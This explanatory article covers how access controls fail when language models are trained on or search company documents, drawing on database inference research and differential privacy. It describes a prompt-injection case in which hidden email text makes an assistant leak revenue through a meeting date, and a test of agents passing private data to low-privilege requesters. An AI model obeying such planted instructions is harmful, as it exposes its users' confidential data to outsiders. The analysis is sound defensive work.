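# Preserving enterprise access controls when AI models are trained or grounded on internal data

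## Permissions, language models and two ways a boundary can fail

Access control governs who may read, change or delete data. A company can keep its payroll from its salespeople, for example, by attaching permissions to the files and checking them whenever somebody tries to open one. Organisations now also connect their files to large language models, which are programs that generate text after learning from very large collections of writing. Some organisations train a model further on internal documents, while others let the model search the documents as it answers. In both cases the employee receives an answer instead of a file, but the permissions are attached to the files, not to the answer.

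### How organisations restrict reading

The basic tool is the access control list (ACL), which is attached to a document and names the people and groups allowed to read it. The glossary entry *access control list*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that the list can also state the kind of access, so a person may be allowed to read a file but not change it.

Take a company with four employees and five files. Ana runs it, Ben heads sales, Chen is a salesperson and Dee handles payroll.

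| File | Ana | Ben | Chen | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1, handbook | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| d2, sales playbook | yes | yes | yes | no |
| d3, price list | yes | yes | yes | no |
| d4, restructuring plan | yes | yes | no | no |
| d5, payroll file | yes | no | no | yes |

The playbook and the price list have identical access lists. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) uses the term security domain for a set of records that all require the same permissions, so the company's five files form four security domains.

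Maintaining access lists person by person becomes laborious and error-prone as staff come and go. Role-based access control instead grants permissions to job roles, and people get the permissions of the roles they hold. If Chen leaves, the successor takes over the salesperson role, and nobody has to edit the lists on d2 and d3. According to NIST's *Role Based Access Control*, David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised the idea in 1992, and by 2010 it covered most users in enterprises of 500 or more.

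Governments often sort documents by level. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set three levels for US national security information: Confidential where disclosure would plausibly cause damage, Secret where the damage would be serious, and Top Secret where it would be exceptionally grave. Clearance for one level normally covers the levels below it. This ranking does not work for the four-person company, because Ben can read the restructuring plan but not the payroll, while Dee can read the payroll but not the plan. Whichever of them had the higher clearance would gain access to a file they should not have.

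All these schemes are based on the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It is easy to overlook that this applies to programs, but an assistant that can read all five files to answer Chen's questions about prices has far more privilege than the job needs.

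### How a model takes in company documents

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how likely each possible next word is. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the model predicts its training text better. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specific dataset, such as a company's own code or contracts. *Position*, a paper by Microsoft researchers (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), gives two commercial reasons for fine-tuning: it embeds specialist knowledge more effectively than supplying documents with each question, and it makes each answer cheaper because the inputs are shorter.

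Fine-tuning can leave a model's original weights unchanged and instead train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. An operator can switch the adapter on or off. The best-known type is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation) module.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) doesn't require training on the company's files. For each question, the system searches a document store and gives the model the question and the passages it finds. The search usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Software computes an embedding for every passage in advance, computes another for the question, and picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. If Chen asks what discount schools get, the search can find the right line of the price list even though it says "education rate" instead of "schools".

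### Why a trained model has no files left to check

Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who knows which users may enter. They also required the system to check every access to every object. A file server can do this. When Chen requests d5, the server finds that Chen is not on d5's list of permitted users and refuses. The server can make this check because the request specifies a file and the file has a list attached.

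Now suppose the company fine-tunes one model on all five files and lets all four employees use it. Training on every passage of every file has adjusted the same set of weights, and the model uses the whole set for each answer. No part of the weights corresponds to the payroll file the way a part of the server's disk does. Chen doesn't name a file when asking a question, and there is no access list to check. The company can now control only who is allowed to use the model.

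Bhatt and colleagues write that such training "flattens internal data silos". *Permit* (2026), a method for adjusting a model's internal activity to the user's permissions, starts from the requirement that the same input must produce different, permitted outputs for users with different permissions. A single set of weights, with nothing added to tell users apart, doesn't meet this requirement because it treats the same question from Ana and Chen identically.

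Filtering the model's output does not fix this. Data loss prevention software scans outgoing text for patterns such as card numbers or health details, but Bhatt and colleagues point out that it cannot determine whether an answer derives from training data the reader is not allowed to see. For example, the same sentence about a senior manager's typical salary could come from the payroll file or from a public job advertisement.

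Retrieval leaves each file intact with its access control list, so the search system can still check a user's permissions before returning a file. Whether it does depends on how the company built it.

### Non-interference

The file server's rule controls who can open each file, but a trained model does not store its training data as separate files with permissions. The company therefore needs a rule that governs the information itself. Non-interference is such a rule, requiring that data a user may not see has no effect on anything that user can observe. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced it.

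Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explains the original version by comparing two runs of a computer system. The first run includes every user's actions, and the second is the same except that all of Dee's actions are deleted. If Dee's work is supposed to stay hidden from Chen, Chen's outputs must be the same in both runs. Rushby also explains that older definitions described security in terms of a mechanism for controlling access, so they offered no guidance where that mechanism was inadequate. Non-interference defines the goal without specifying a mechanism, so it can be applied to a technology that nobody had in mind in 1982.

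Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, carried the idea over to machine learning. Let $D$ be the company's documents, $\ell(d)$ the set of people on the ACL of document $d$, and $U$ the set of people who will see an answer. The documents that every one of those people may read are

$$D_U = \{\, d \in D : U \subseteq \ell(d) \,\}.$$

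This set is d1, d2 and d3 for Chen alone, but it shrinks to the handbook for Chen and Dee together, because adding a reader can only remove documents from it.

Write $f(x, D, U)$ for the system's answer to question $x$. The answer is partly random, since training involves chance and models usually pick their words with some chance as well, so the definition compares probabilities. The system satisfies non-interference if, for every audience $U$, every question $x$, every set $S$ of possible answers and every pair of document collections $D$ and $D'$,

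$$D_U = D'_U \;\Longrightarrow\; \Pr[f(x,D,U)\in S] = \Pr[f(x,D',U)\in S].$$

This means that changing the files the audience may not read, in any way, must leave the probability of each possible answer exactly the same. If someone doubles a salary in d5, cancels the restructuring in d4, and rebuilds the system from scratch, Chen must still get each answer with the same probability as before.

The model trained on all five files fails because changing the payroll file would change the training text and, in general, the model's weights and the probabilities of Chen's answers, if only slightly. Wutschitz and colleagues conclude that only people cleared for the entire training set could safely use such a model, which in this company means only Ana. The company could instead train only on what everyone may read, but that would leave just the handbook.

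Retrieval can pass the test if the model was trained only on public data and the search returns only passages from $D_U$. The answer then has the form $g_\theta(x, D_U)$, where $g_\theta$ is the public model with weights $\theta$. The forbidden documents are not an input, so they cannot affect the answer. This relies on the access lists being right. If a list is technically valid but wider than anyone intended, a fault known as oversharing, the system passes the test but still exposes the file.

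Under this strict standard, a model trained on the payroll fails if changing the payroll would change its choice of words at all, even if it never prints a salary. Jayaraman and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that an organisation either achieves access control or does not, and that merely making leaks unlikely is unsatisfactory. Not every file needs this much protection, but the owner of a system that meets the standard does not have to argue about which small shifts in wording an attacker could exploit.

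### Leaks by influence and leaks by combination

Non-interference separates two failures that look alike to the person reading the answer.

In a leak by influence, data the user isn't allowed to see affects the answer. For example, Chen asks the model trained on all five files whether any office is closing, and the reply paraphrases the restructuring plan.

In a leak by combination, the user is permitted to read every input, but the answer still reveals something protected. Suppose the Leeds office will close on 31 March under a restructuring plan that Chen may not read. Chen may read the handbook, which lets staff book desks in Leeds until the end of March; the sales playbook, which moves the Leeds accounts to the Manchester team from April; and the price list, which has no Leeds delivery rates after the first quarter. When Chen asks an assistant what to tell customers in Leeds about the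 spring, it retrieves these three passages and replies that the office appears to be closing. The assistant did not use the restructuring plan and would have given the same reply if the plan had been deleted from the server, but the reply still reveals the closure to Chen.

Filtering documents by permission before they reach the model can prevent leaks by influence. It does not prevent leaks by combination, because the user is allowed to read every document involved. The access list on d4 protects that file but does not record that the closure of the Leeds office is secret, so comparing access lists could not show that the answer revealed it.

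Wutschitz and colleagues argue that users of a non-interfering system gain nothing beyond what they could obtain by opening the documents they already have access to. This is correct, but it means the guarantee does not prevent users from learning something new when the system combines those documents. Chen could have read the three files and drawn the conclusion without the assistant. However, few salespeople would think to combine a desk-booking rule with a table of delivery rates, while an assistant does so in seconds to answer a question. The US government can treat a fact as secret even if people could piece it together from unclassified records. The executive order of 2009 allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an association that meets the standard for classification and that no single item reveals.

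Database researchers encountered the same difficulty decades ago as the problems of inference and aggregation. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) restates it for AI agents, programs in which a model chooses its own searches and actions. The problem is to decide whether a user who is permitted to see documents $d_1, \dots, d_j$ is also authorised to have the result $r$ that a function $f$ produces from them. With an agent, $f$ is a neural network with no formal specification, and the set of documents may not be known in advance. The paper describes the general case as unsolved. Tighter permissions on each source do not solve the problem by themselves. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), even under least privilege, where every tool is restricted to what it needs, an agent can still assemble unauthorised knowledge from several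 permitted results.

### Who causes a leak

The obvious threat is a curious employee. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication in protecting a shared computer was that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user, and a company's AI assistant is that kind of shared computer. An employee has an account, a password and good reason to ask it questions all day, and can rephrase a question about salaries as many times as they like.

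An employee asking an ordinary question can do the same damage unintentionally. On a file server, Chen has to request the payroll file to see it, but an assistant may reveal its contents when Chen only wants help with an email. *EAIR* (2026), a set of tests for teams of AI agents in companies, includes a similar case, in which a requester with few privileges sends a planning request that doesn't ask for private data. The assistant can search only a public directory, so it delegates to a specialist agent that can read the full record. The specialist replies in free text, which the assistant can pass on to the requester. Unique marker strings in four fields of each record show which private details leaked. Among other conditions, the test varies whether the requester's identity is sent with the delegated task. Without it, the specialist cannot determine whose permissions apply.

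The third possible cause is an outsider who writes text that the system reads. Bhatt and colleagues describe an email that proposes a meeting and also contains hidden instructions for the recipient's assistant, for instance in white letters on a white background. The instructions are to look up a project's revenue in millions and suggest that number as the date. When the recipient asks for a draft reply, the assistant finds the figure of $7 million and proposes 7 May. The recipient sees a normal message and sends it, which reveals the revenue to the outsider.

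If the recipient were Ana, a check of Ana's permissions would have found nothing wrong, since Ana may read the revenue figure, but the outsider may not. This is a leak by influence if $U$ includes everyone who will read the reply, because $D_U$ for Ana and an outsider together contains none of the five files.

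## What database research found about inference and aggregation

In the 1970s, researchers found that people could combine permitted answers from statistical databases to learn confidential information. These databases answer questions about groups of people while keeping each person's record confidential. For example, a hospital might let outsiders ask how many patients have a certain illness, but not whether a particular patient has it. In *The Tracker*, Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) showed how to extract individual records from almost any database that relies on refusing questions about very small groups, a safeguard many designers had thought sufficient.

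### A salary from two permitted totals

Suppose a company has ten employees and lets analysts ask for salary totals. An analyst specifies a group by characteristics such as sex and job, and the database returns the number of people in the group and their combined salary.

| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Women, engineers | 1 | 120,000 |
| Women, other jobs | 4 | 290,000 |
| Men, engineers | 3 | 270,000 |
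| Men, other jobs | 2 | 130,000 |

If a database of ten people refuses any total covering fewer than three of them, it also has to refuse totals covering more than seven. Otherwise, an analyst could subtract the total for nine people from the total for all ten to get the remaining person's value.

An analyst who wants the salary of the only woman engineer can't ask for it directly, because that group has one member. Instead, the analyst asks for the total salary of all women, which is 410,000 for five people, and then the total for women who are not engineers, which is 290,000 for four people. The database answers both questions because both groups are within the limits. The difference, 120,000, is the engineer's salary. Subtracting the headcounts, 5 − 4 = 1, confirms that she is the only one.

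The attack works whenever the attacker can split a description of one person into two parts, $A$ and $B$. Here $A$ is "woman" and $B$ is "engineer". Everyone in $A$ either has characteristic $B$ or lacks it, so if $q$ stands for a headcount or a total,

$$q(A \text{ and } B) = q(A) - q(A \text{ and not } B).$$

The description "$A$ and not $B$" is called a tracker. If the groups on the right were too small to query, the attacker could add the same unrelated people to both, such as the three male engineers, and the subtraction would remove them.

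This tracker works for only one person. Denning and colleagues also introduced a general tracker, which works for the whole database. Let $n$ be the number of records and $k$ the smallest group the database will answer for, so that it accepts groups of $k$ to $n-k$. A general tracker is any description $T$ that fits between $2k$ and $n-2k$ people. The attacker can then work out the total for any forbidden small group $C$:

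$$q(C) = q(C \text{ or } T) + q(C \text{ or not } T) - \big[\,q(T) + q(\text{not } T)\,\big].$$

The first two terms count everyone in $C$ twice and everyone else once. The bracket counts everyone once, so only $C$ is left.

If the company relaxes its limit to $k=2$, the description "women" is a general tracker, because it matches five people and five lies between 4 and 6. Suppose the company has one apprentice, a man who earns 50,000, and the attacker doesn't know the apprentice's sex. The total for "women or apprentice" is 460,000 over six people, and the total for "men or apprentice" is 400,000 over five. The two totals add up to 860,000. Subtracting the 810,000 that women and men earn together leaves the apprentice's salary of 50,000.

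Stricter limits do not solve the problem. A general tracker can exist only if $k$ is at most a quarter of $n$, so there is none when the ten-person company sets its limit at three. The woman engineer's salary still leaked under that limit. Denning and colleagues also describe a method that uses a pair of descriptions and can work for $k$ up to a third of $n$. Even above that, trackers for particular individuals usually exist. The researchers conclude that severe size limits would make the database useless for statistics and still not secure the records.

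Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues cite Jan Schlörer's work on a medical database, where ten or fewer characteristics were enough to single out 98 of 100 randomly chosen patients. Someone who knew ten characteristics of such a patient could find a tracker, if one existed, by trying at most 1,024 combinations.

The size rule fails because it checks one question at a time, while the leak comes from combining two answers. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, made the same criticism of access control in general. They noted that even the newer mechanisms of their day tracked where the information in a file had come from but not what a user had already received, and concluded that such mechanisms were the wrong tool for this problem. Denning and colleagues wrote that a database cannot both keep records completely secret and give exact statistics for any group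 a user describes.

### Inference in multilevel databases

Military databases served a different purpose but had the same problem. A multilevel database stores records of several classifications together and shows each user only the records their clearance covers. A clerk with no clearance and an officer with a Secret clearance can run the same query and get different rows.

Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues (1996), in *NCSC Technical Report*, surveyed the research on these systems for the US National Computer Security Center. They describe the inference problem as users deducing more highly classified information from less classified data they are allowed to see. Users can do this without breaking a security mechanism. The deduction works equally well if the protected fact was never in the database, just as Chen could work out the Leeds closure with the restructuring plan deleted.

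Teresa Lunt's account of a 1991 workshop, published in *Research Directions in Database Security IV* (Burns, 1993), includes a real case. One participant had found that in US classification guides, individual cargo movements were unclassified but the plan that determined them was classified. Anyone who observes enough of the movements can start to reconstruct the plan.

Data from which users can work out a protected fact forms an inference channel. Ashby and colleagues report three types, defined by researchers at SRI International, a research institute, according to how firmly the conclusion follows:

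- In a deductive channel, the protected fact follows by formal proof from the visible data. Chen would have one if the handbook stated that the company closes every office whose desks nobody can book.
- In an abductive channel, the proof goes through once the user adds some assumptions. Chen might assume that the company wouldn't move accounts away from an office it meant to keep.
- In a probabilistic channel, the visible data makes the protected fact more likely than its owner is willing to accept.

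The inference in the Leeds example is at least abductive. A control that checks only for strict proofs would miss it, although most people would draw the conclusion.

Dorothy Denning and Matthew Morgenstern proposed in 1986 to measure the size of a leak. Let $H(y)$ be a user's uncertainty about a secret $y$, and $H_x(y)$ the uncertainty that remains after the user has seen $x$. The measure is the share of uncertainty that $x$ removes:

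$$\mathrm{INFER}(x \to y) = \frac{H(y) - H_x(y)}{H(y)}.$$

The measure is 0 if $x$ reveals nothing about $y$ and 1 if $x$ fully determines $y$. Suppose Chen knows that one of four offices will close and thinks each is equally likely, which amounts to two bits of uncertainty. If the price list rules out two of the offices, one bit remains and the measure is 0.5.

The measure treats inference as a matter of degree, which suits most real cases, but its inventors pointed out two serious drawbacks. First, $H_x(y)$ is difficult or impossible to calculate in practice, because doing so requires knowing how a person would reason from $x$. Second, the measure doesn't account for the effort an inference takes. An encrypted message usually determines the original text, because an attacker could try every key, so it counts as a complete leak even if trying every key would take impractically long.

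### Aggregation by association and by quantity

Aggregation is a related problem. Ashby and colleagues take their definition from a 1989 paper by Lunt, which limits the term to cases where someone has explicitly classified a collection higher than the items in it. An inference weakness therefore exists whether or not anyone has noticed it, while aggregation begins with an owner's decision about a particular collection. Owners often make that decision to prevent an inference.

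One form is aggregation by association. A list of employees and a list of the salaries a company pays may each be harmless, while the link between a name and a salary is sensitive. Database designers can store the names in one table, the salaries in another, and the links in a third table with a higher classification. Users can then read both lists but can't match them up. Ashby and colleagues regard this form as solved, but the solution needs data that comes in separate fields, so it doesn't work for a memo that gives the name and the salary in one sentence.

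Aggregation by quantity is much harder. The standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone directory, in which each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. Owners accept such rules as a compromise. The agency's staff could not work if every phone number were secret, but the complete book would show an adversary how many people the agency employs and in which departments. Similarly, a report of one broken circuit in a communications network is of little use to an attacker, but a list of all the broken circuits could show that the network currently depends on a single link.

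To enforce such a rule, someone has to set a limit on the number of items. Participants at the 1991 workshop heard about army systems in which more than five records were secret and five or fewer were unclassified. Some participants objected that the real secret was something a reader could infer from the records, rather than the set itself. If so, counting records is only a rough way to protect the secret, because three well-chosen records might reveal it while a hundred others might not.

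Ashby and colleagues illustrate this with an invented technology company that wants to hide which critical technologies it works on. One employee's degree subject is harmless, but the whole staff's degree subjects would reveal those technologies. They cannot say how many records would be too many, because that depends on whose records the user collects. The subjects of everyone on a single project might be enough. They found no satisfactory general way to enforce rules based on quantity, and they mention that some researchers consider such rules fundamentally unsound.

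A simple scheme is to divide the data. If each user may see at most 300 of 1,000 records, an administrator can split the records into ten blocks of 100 and let each user open three. This limits what one person can collect, but a user who needs a single record from a fourth block can't get it, even if they have seen only two records.

### Raising classifications

If visible data reveals a secret, the owner can raise the classification of that data. The company could narrow the channel by hiding the Leeds delivery rates from Chen, but Chen would then be unable to quote a delivery price to a customer in Leeds. At the extreme, the owner gives everything the highest classification. Uncleared users can infer nothing from data they can't open, but the organisation must then either clear people for far more than they should see or stop them from working.

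Some data cannot be reclassified because it is already public or the law requires its publication. Ashby and colleagues also cite a warning from the researcher Leonard Binns that raising one item's classification can open new inference channels elsewhere. A 1986 result showed that, for one common type of dependency between fields, choosing labels that close the channels while keeping as much data as possible available is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time.

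Software can find some inference channels before a database goes into use. SRI's prototype tool DISSECT searched for pairs of tables connected by two routes, one more highly classified than the other. For example, a database may classify the link between a project and its client but list the same contact person under both. DISSECT could then raise classification labels automatically, taking into account how each change would affect users. It could not determine whether two routes meant the same thing, so a person had to decide which of its findings mattered. It also had little information beyond the database's design, so it could not have predicted what a salesperson would infer from a desk-booking rule.

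### Storing two versions of a record

Hiding a record can itself create a channel. Suppose an air transport database requires every flight number to be unique and contains a Secret record for flight 101, which is carrying troops. A clerk without clearance sees no flight 101 and tries to enter one carrying food.

If the database rejects the entry as a duplicate, the clerk learns that a hidden flight 101 exists. If it overwrites the old entry instead, the Secret record is lost. Polyinstantiation avoids both outcomes by keeping two records for the same flight. The database treats the classification as part of the record's identifier, so "101, Unclassified" and "101, Secret" don't conflict. The clerk sees only the record listing food, while the cleared officer can see both.

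An owner can also use the lower record for a cover story, which is false information that hides the existence of the true value. *Multilevel Security (MLS)* (2021), a set of lecture slides from the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, explains that owners use false data because marking a field as not released would itself reveal that there is something to release.

The drawback is that the database now contains contradictory records, and someone has to know which one to believe. According to Lunt's account of the 1991 workshop, the US Air Force's Military Airlift Command was building a system that assumed the more highly classified version was valid and showed cleared users only that version. This is sensible for cover stories, but if the clerk's entry is a correction, the officer never sees it.

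Polyinstantiation also can't handle some conflicts in systems that let users write records above their own clearance, which they can't read afterwards. If the clerk submits a Secret record for flight 101 and one already exists, the two would have the same number and classification, so the database can't store the new one. It must either return an error, which reveals that a Secret record already exists, or discard the clerk's data without notice.

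### Auditing questions, and what a refusal reveals

The tracker attack works because the database checks each question separately from the ones before it. Query auditing keeps a record of what each user has already learned. Before answering a new question, the system checks whether the answer, combined with that record, would expose something protected, and refuses if it would. It would answer the question about all women, then refuse the one about women who are not engineers.

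LOCK Data Views, a research project from around 1990, applied the idea to classified databases. It kept a history of the files it had used to answer users with low clearance. Once those users had received data from enough files to infer something more sensitive, the system raised the classification of the answer, the file, or the process making the request. Ashby and colleagues warn that the approach may be too cumbersome for practical use and that it detects only a limited range of inferences.

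Auditing also has a less obvious flaw. Suppose a user may ask for the highest salary in a group, and the auditor refuses any answer that would reveal exactly what one person earns. The user asks about Ana, Ben and Chen and receives the answer 150,000, which could be the salary of any of them. The user then asks about Ben and Chen only.

If Ben or Chen earns 150,000, the true answer is again 150,000. That answer doesn't show which of them earns it, so the auditor can release it. If both earn less, the true answer is lower and would reveal that Ana earns the 150,000, so the auditor refuses. But the auditor refuses only in this case, so the user can conclude from the refusal that Ana earns 150,000.

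The flaw arises because the auditor uses the true answer to decide whether to refuse a question. Shmatikov's university lecture *Query Auditing* covers a remedy called simulatable auditing, which Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed in 2005. It allows the auditor to use only the earlier questions, the answers already given and the new question. The user has the same information and could run the same procedure to predict a refusal, so the refusal tells the user nothing new.

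In the salary example, a simulatable auditor considers every answer possible given the first reply. An answer below 150,000 is possible and would expose Ana, so the auditor refuses regardless of the true salaries. It therefore also refuses when the true answer would have been harmless. Later work extended the range of questions such auditors can handle. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, for instance, proposes a method for users who mix sums, maximums, minimums and deviations.

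### The Chinese Wall

Financial firms restricted whom an analyst could advise based on the confidential information the analyst had already seen. For example, an analyst who had seen one oil company's confidential plans could not advise its competitor. Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, turned this existing rule into a model for computer systems. In Britain at the time, the Stock Exchange's version of the rule had the force of law.

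The model groups files by company and groups competing companies into conflict classes. A new analyst may open any company's files. After that, the analyst may open a file only if it belongs to a company whose files they have already opened, or to a conflict class in which they have opened nothing. An analyst who starts with either Oil Company A or Oil Company B can no longer open the other's files, but can still open Bank A's.

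The system must keep a record of what each person has opened across all the programs they use. Brewer and Nash point out that if it kept a separate record for each combination of user and program, an analyst could open one oil company's data in one program and its competitor's in another.

Restricting what each analyst can read does not stop one client's data from reaching an analyst who works for a competitor. Suppose one analyst has access to Oil Company A and Bank A, and a colleague has access to Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first analyst copies a figure from Oil Company A into Bank A's file, the colleague can read it there. Brewer and Nash therefore allow an analyst to write to a company's file only if the analyst can read no other company's confidential data. As a result, an analyst with two clients can write to neither client's files. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*,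 considered this too restrictive and replaced it with a rule that adds walls as information moves.

The policy also affects staffing. A firm with five car makers among its clients needs at least five analysts, because each analyst may see only one car maker's files. Five may still be too few, because if all five choose Oil Company A as their oil client, none of them can open Oil Company B's files.

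Brewer and Nash argued that the standard military model could not fully express this policy, because it decides access by fixed labels and does not record what a person has already read. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, responded with a way to enforce the policy using such labels. Under either approach, the rule works because it forbids an analyst from reading both of two oil companies' files, regardless of what the analyst could deduce from them. Someone must therefore know in advance which combinations are dangerous. Business competitors are easy to list, but no one would have put a handbook and a price list in the same conflict class.

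*Aggregation in Relational Databases* (Motro, Marks and Jajodia, 1994) describes a finer approach for cases like the telephone directory. The owner defines a sensitive collection and limits how much of it any user may receive. The system records which entries each user has seen, so looking up the same number twice counts once. It also recognises some equivalent questions. If everyone in Division A works in Building 1, and the staff of Building 1 are a sensitive collection, then questions about Division A count towards the same limit. The method covers only single-table databases and queries with simple conditions.

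### Reconstruction from inexact answers

Apart from cover stories, the controls described so far either give a true answer or withhold it. A statistical database can instead add a small error to every answer. If the database had added a random error of a few tens of thousands to each total, subtracting one total from another would have given only a rough estimate of the engineer's salary. Dinur and Nissim worked out in 2003 how large such errors must be to protect privacy.

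*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result. A database has records on $n$ people, each with a secret that is either 0 or 1, such as whether they have a certain illness. The attacker knows everything else about them and asks how many people in various groups have the secret value 1. Each answer is wrong by at most $\alpha n$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 1,000 people, an answer can be off by up to 50.

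In the first version of the attack, the attacker asks about every possible group, which takes $2^n$ questions, and then picks any list of secrets consistent with all the answers. That list is wrong for at most $4\alpha n$ of the $n$ people, so with errors of 5 per cent it is right for at least 80 per cent.

To prove this, suppose the attacker's list is wrong for more than $4\alpha n$ people. Then it is wrong in the same direction for more than $2\alpha n$ of them, say by giving 0 where the truth is 1. The attacker has asked about exactly this group, since the questions covered every group. The list gives a count of zero for the group, while the true count is more than $2\alpha n$. But both counts must lie within $\alpha n$ of the database's answer, so they can differ by at most $2\alpha n$. This is a contradiction, so the list is wrong for at most $4\alpha n$ people.

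Nobody can ask $2^n$ questions of a large database, so Dinur and Nissim gave a second attack that needs only a number of random questions proportional to $n$. It finds the list by linear programming, a standard and fast method. The number of secrets it gets wrong is roughly proportional to $\alpha^2 n^2$, so it recovers most of the database only when the errors in the answers are well below $\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 people, $\sqrt{n}$ is 100, so a database that answers thousands of such questions to within a few people is vulnerable to this attack.

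Cohen and colleagues quote a textbook by Dwork and Roth: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy." The attacks also work in practice. Some of the group reconstructed data from Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent reconstruction while adding less noise than the theory requires. The US Census Bureau carried out a larger demonstration in 2018, which led it to change how it protected the results of the 2020 census.

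Errors large enough to stop reconstruction do not guarantee privacy, because a sound guarantee has to cover each person. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a database that answers every question from the same randomly chosen half of its records. No attacker could recover the other half, but the answers could expose everything about the people in the chosen half.

### Differential privacy

The reconstruction result led directly to such a guarantee. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit, set by a parameter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), on how much one record can change the distribution of outputs. Let $M$ be a randomised procedure that answers questions about a database. It is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

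$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding or removing a person's record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is 2.72, and with $\varepsilon = 5$ it is 148, which is little protection. The definition resembles non-interference but allows each record a small influence on the output. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0 would remove that influence, as non-interference requires, but would make the statistics useless.

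A common way to meet the definition is to add random noise whose average size is the largest effect one record can have on the answer, divided by $\varepsilon$. If no salary exceeds 200,000 and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the noise added to a salary total must have an average size of 200,000. This protects the woman engineer but makes the statistics useless, because the total for all five women is only 410,000. In a survey of 100,000 people, the same noise would shift the average salary by about 2. Differential privacy therefore works best for large groups, and a company of ten cannot publish useful salary totals under it.

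Repeated questions weaken the guarantee by a predictable amount. If a database answers two questions, each with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the two answers together satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon = 1$. An operator can cap the total $\varepsilon$ and stop answering when the cap is reached. The cap holds for anything anyone computes from the answers, so the operator doesn't need to anticipate trackers or other attacks.

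The guarantee covers one record at a time. When a secret appears in many records, the limit is much looser. For ten records, $\varepsilon$ is multiplied by ten. This matters for company documents because dozens of emails may mention the same restructuring.

Differential privacy also addresses a different problem from access control. Dwork writes in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that it arose where privacy is difficult even after an organisation has solved how to control who can access information, how it flows and how it is used. Differential privacy adds noise to results, which suits an analyst who needs an approximate average but would make the answer worthless to Chen, who needs the exact price from the price list.

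### Limits that researchers accepted

Much of this work assumed that users reason only from what is in the database, which is called the closed-world assumption. Real users also know their trade, read the news and talk to colleagues. Ashby and colleagues report the view that no general solution to the inference problem is possible, because no system can account for outside knowledge and human reasoning. Differential privacy doesn't remove this limit. Suppose Chen has heard that Dee earns 5,000 less than the average payroll manager in the region. If a survey publishes an accurate average, Chen learns Dee's salary, even if Dee never took part. Differential privacy permits this because the result didn't depend on Dee's data.

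Users can also combine their answers. If one analyst asks for the total for all women and a colleague asks for the total for women who are not engineers, they can subtract to get the total for women engineers, though neither has a suspicious query history. Ashby and colleagues call collusion a difficult threat and say that auditing does not address it. An auditor could stop these two analysts by treating all employees as one user, but once anyone had asked the first question, nobody in the company could ever ask the second, even with a good reason. A differential privacy budget shared by everyone has the same drawback, since a few busy analysts can use it up for the rest.

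Finally, controls based on history need a complete history. Ashby and colleagues write that tracking all the data a user had seen had seemed an insurmountable task, and each new question requires a comparison with the whole record. Deleting old entries makes the task manageable, but it lets users get around the control by waiting. If the company clears its records every January, an analyst can ask for the women's total in December and for the total without the engineer after the records are cleared. Unless salaries have changed in between, the subtraction still gives 120,000.

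## Getting permissions right before a model uses them

Multilevel databases and query auditors depend on somebody having already decided correctly who may read what, which is often not the case in a company's file store. Suppose Ben saves the restructuring plan on a site that every employee can open, and Chen then asks an assistant for help with next year's sales goals. The assistant finds the plan, confirms that Chen is on its access list, and quotes the Leeds closure. No check has failed, and the system even satisfies non-interference, because Chen may now read the plan.

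Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails, chats and documents, can disclose overshared files in this way. According to Microsoft, each prompt runs with the user's permissions, so an answer can include only items the user can already open. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks of deploying Copilot.

### How access becomes too wide

Microsoft 365 keeps shared files in SharePoint, which groups them into sites. A site's owner can give access to a built-in group called "Everyone except external users". This takes seconds and opens the site to the entire staff, including people hired later. Microsoft observes that people don't always pay attention to the permissions of the folder they are uploading to, so colleagues may save files there without realising who can read them.

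Sharing links widen access one file or folder at a time. An "Anyone" link works for anyone who has it, inside or outside the company, and a "People in your organization" link works for any employee who has it. People forward these links, which can keep working long after a project ends.

Access through nested groups is harder to spot. Suppose the restructuring plan's access list names only a group called Planning, whose members are Ana and Ben. Ben later adds the whole Sales group to Planning so that salespeople can see a shared calendar. Chen, who is in Sales, can now read the plan, although nobody has edited its access list and Chen's name isn't on it.

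People rarely complain about having too much access, so overly broad permissions persist. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes a hypothetical budgeting site whose owner hasn't set proper permissions because few staff know the site exists. When a marketing specialist asks Copilot about budgets, Copilot answers from that site.

### The effort of searching

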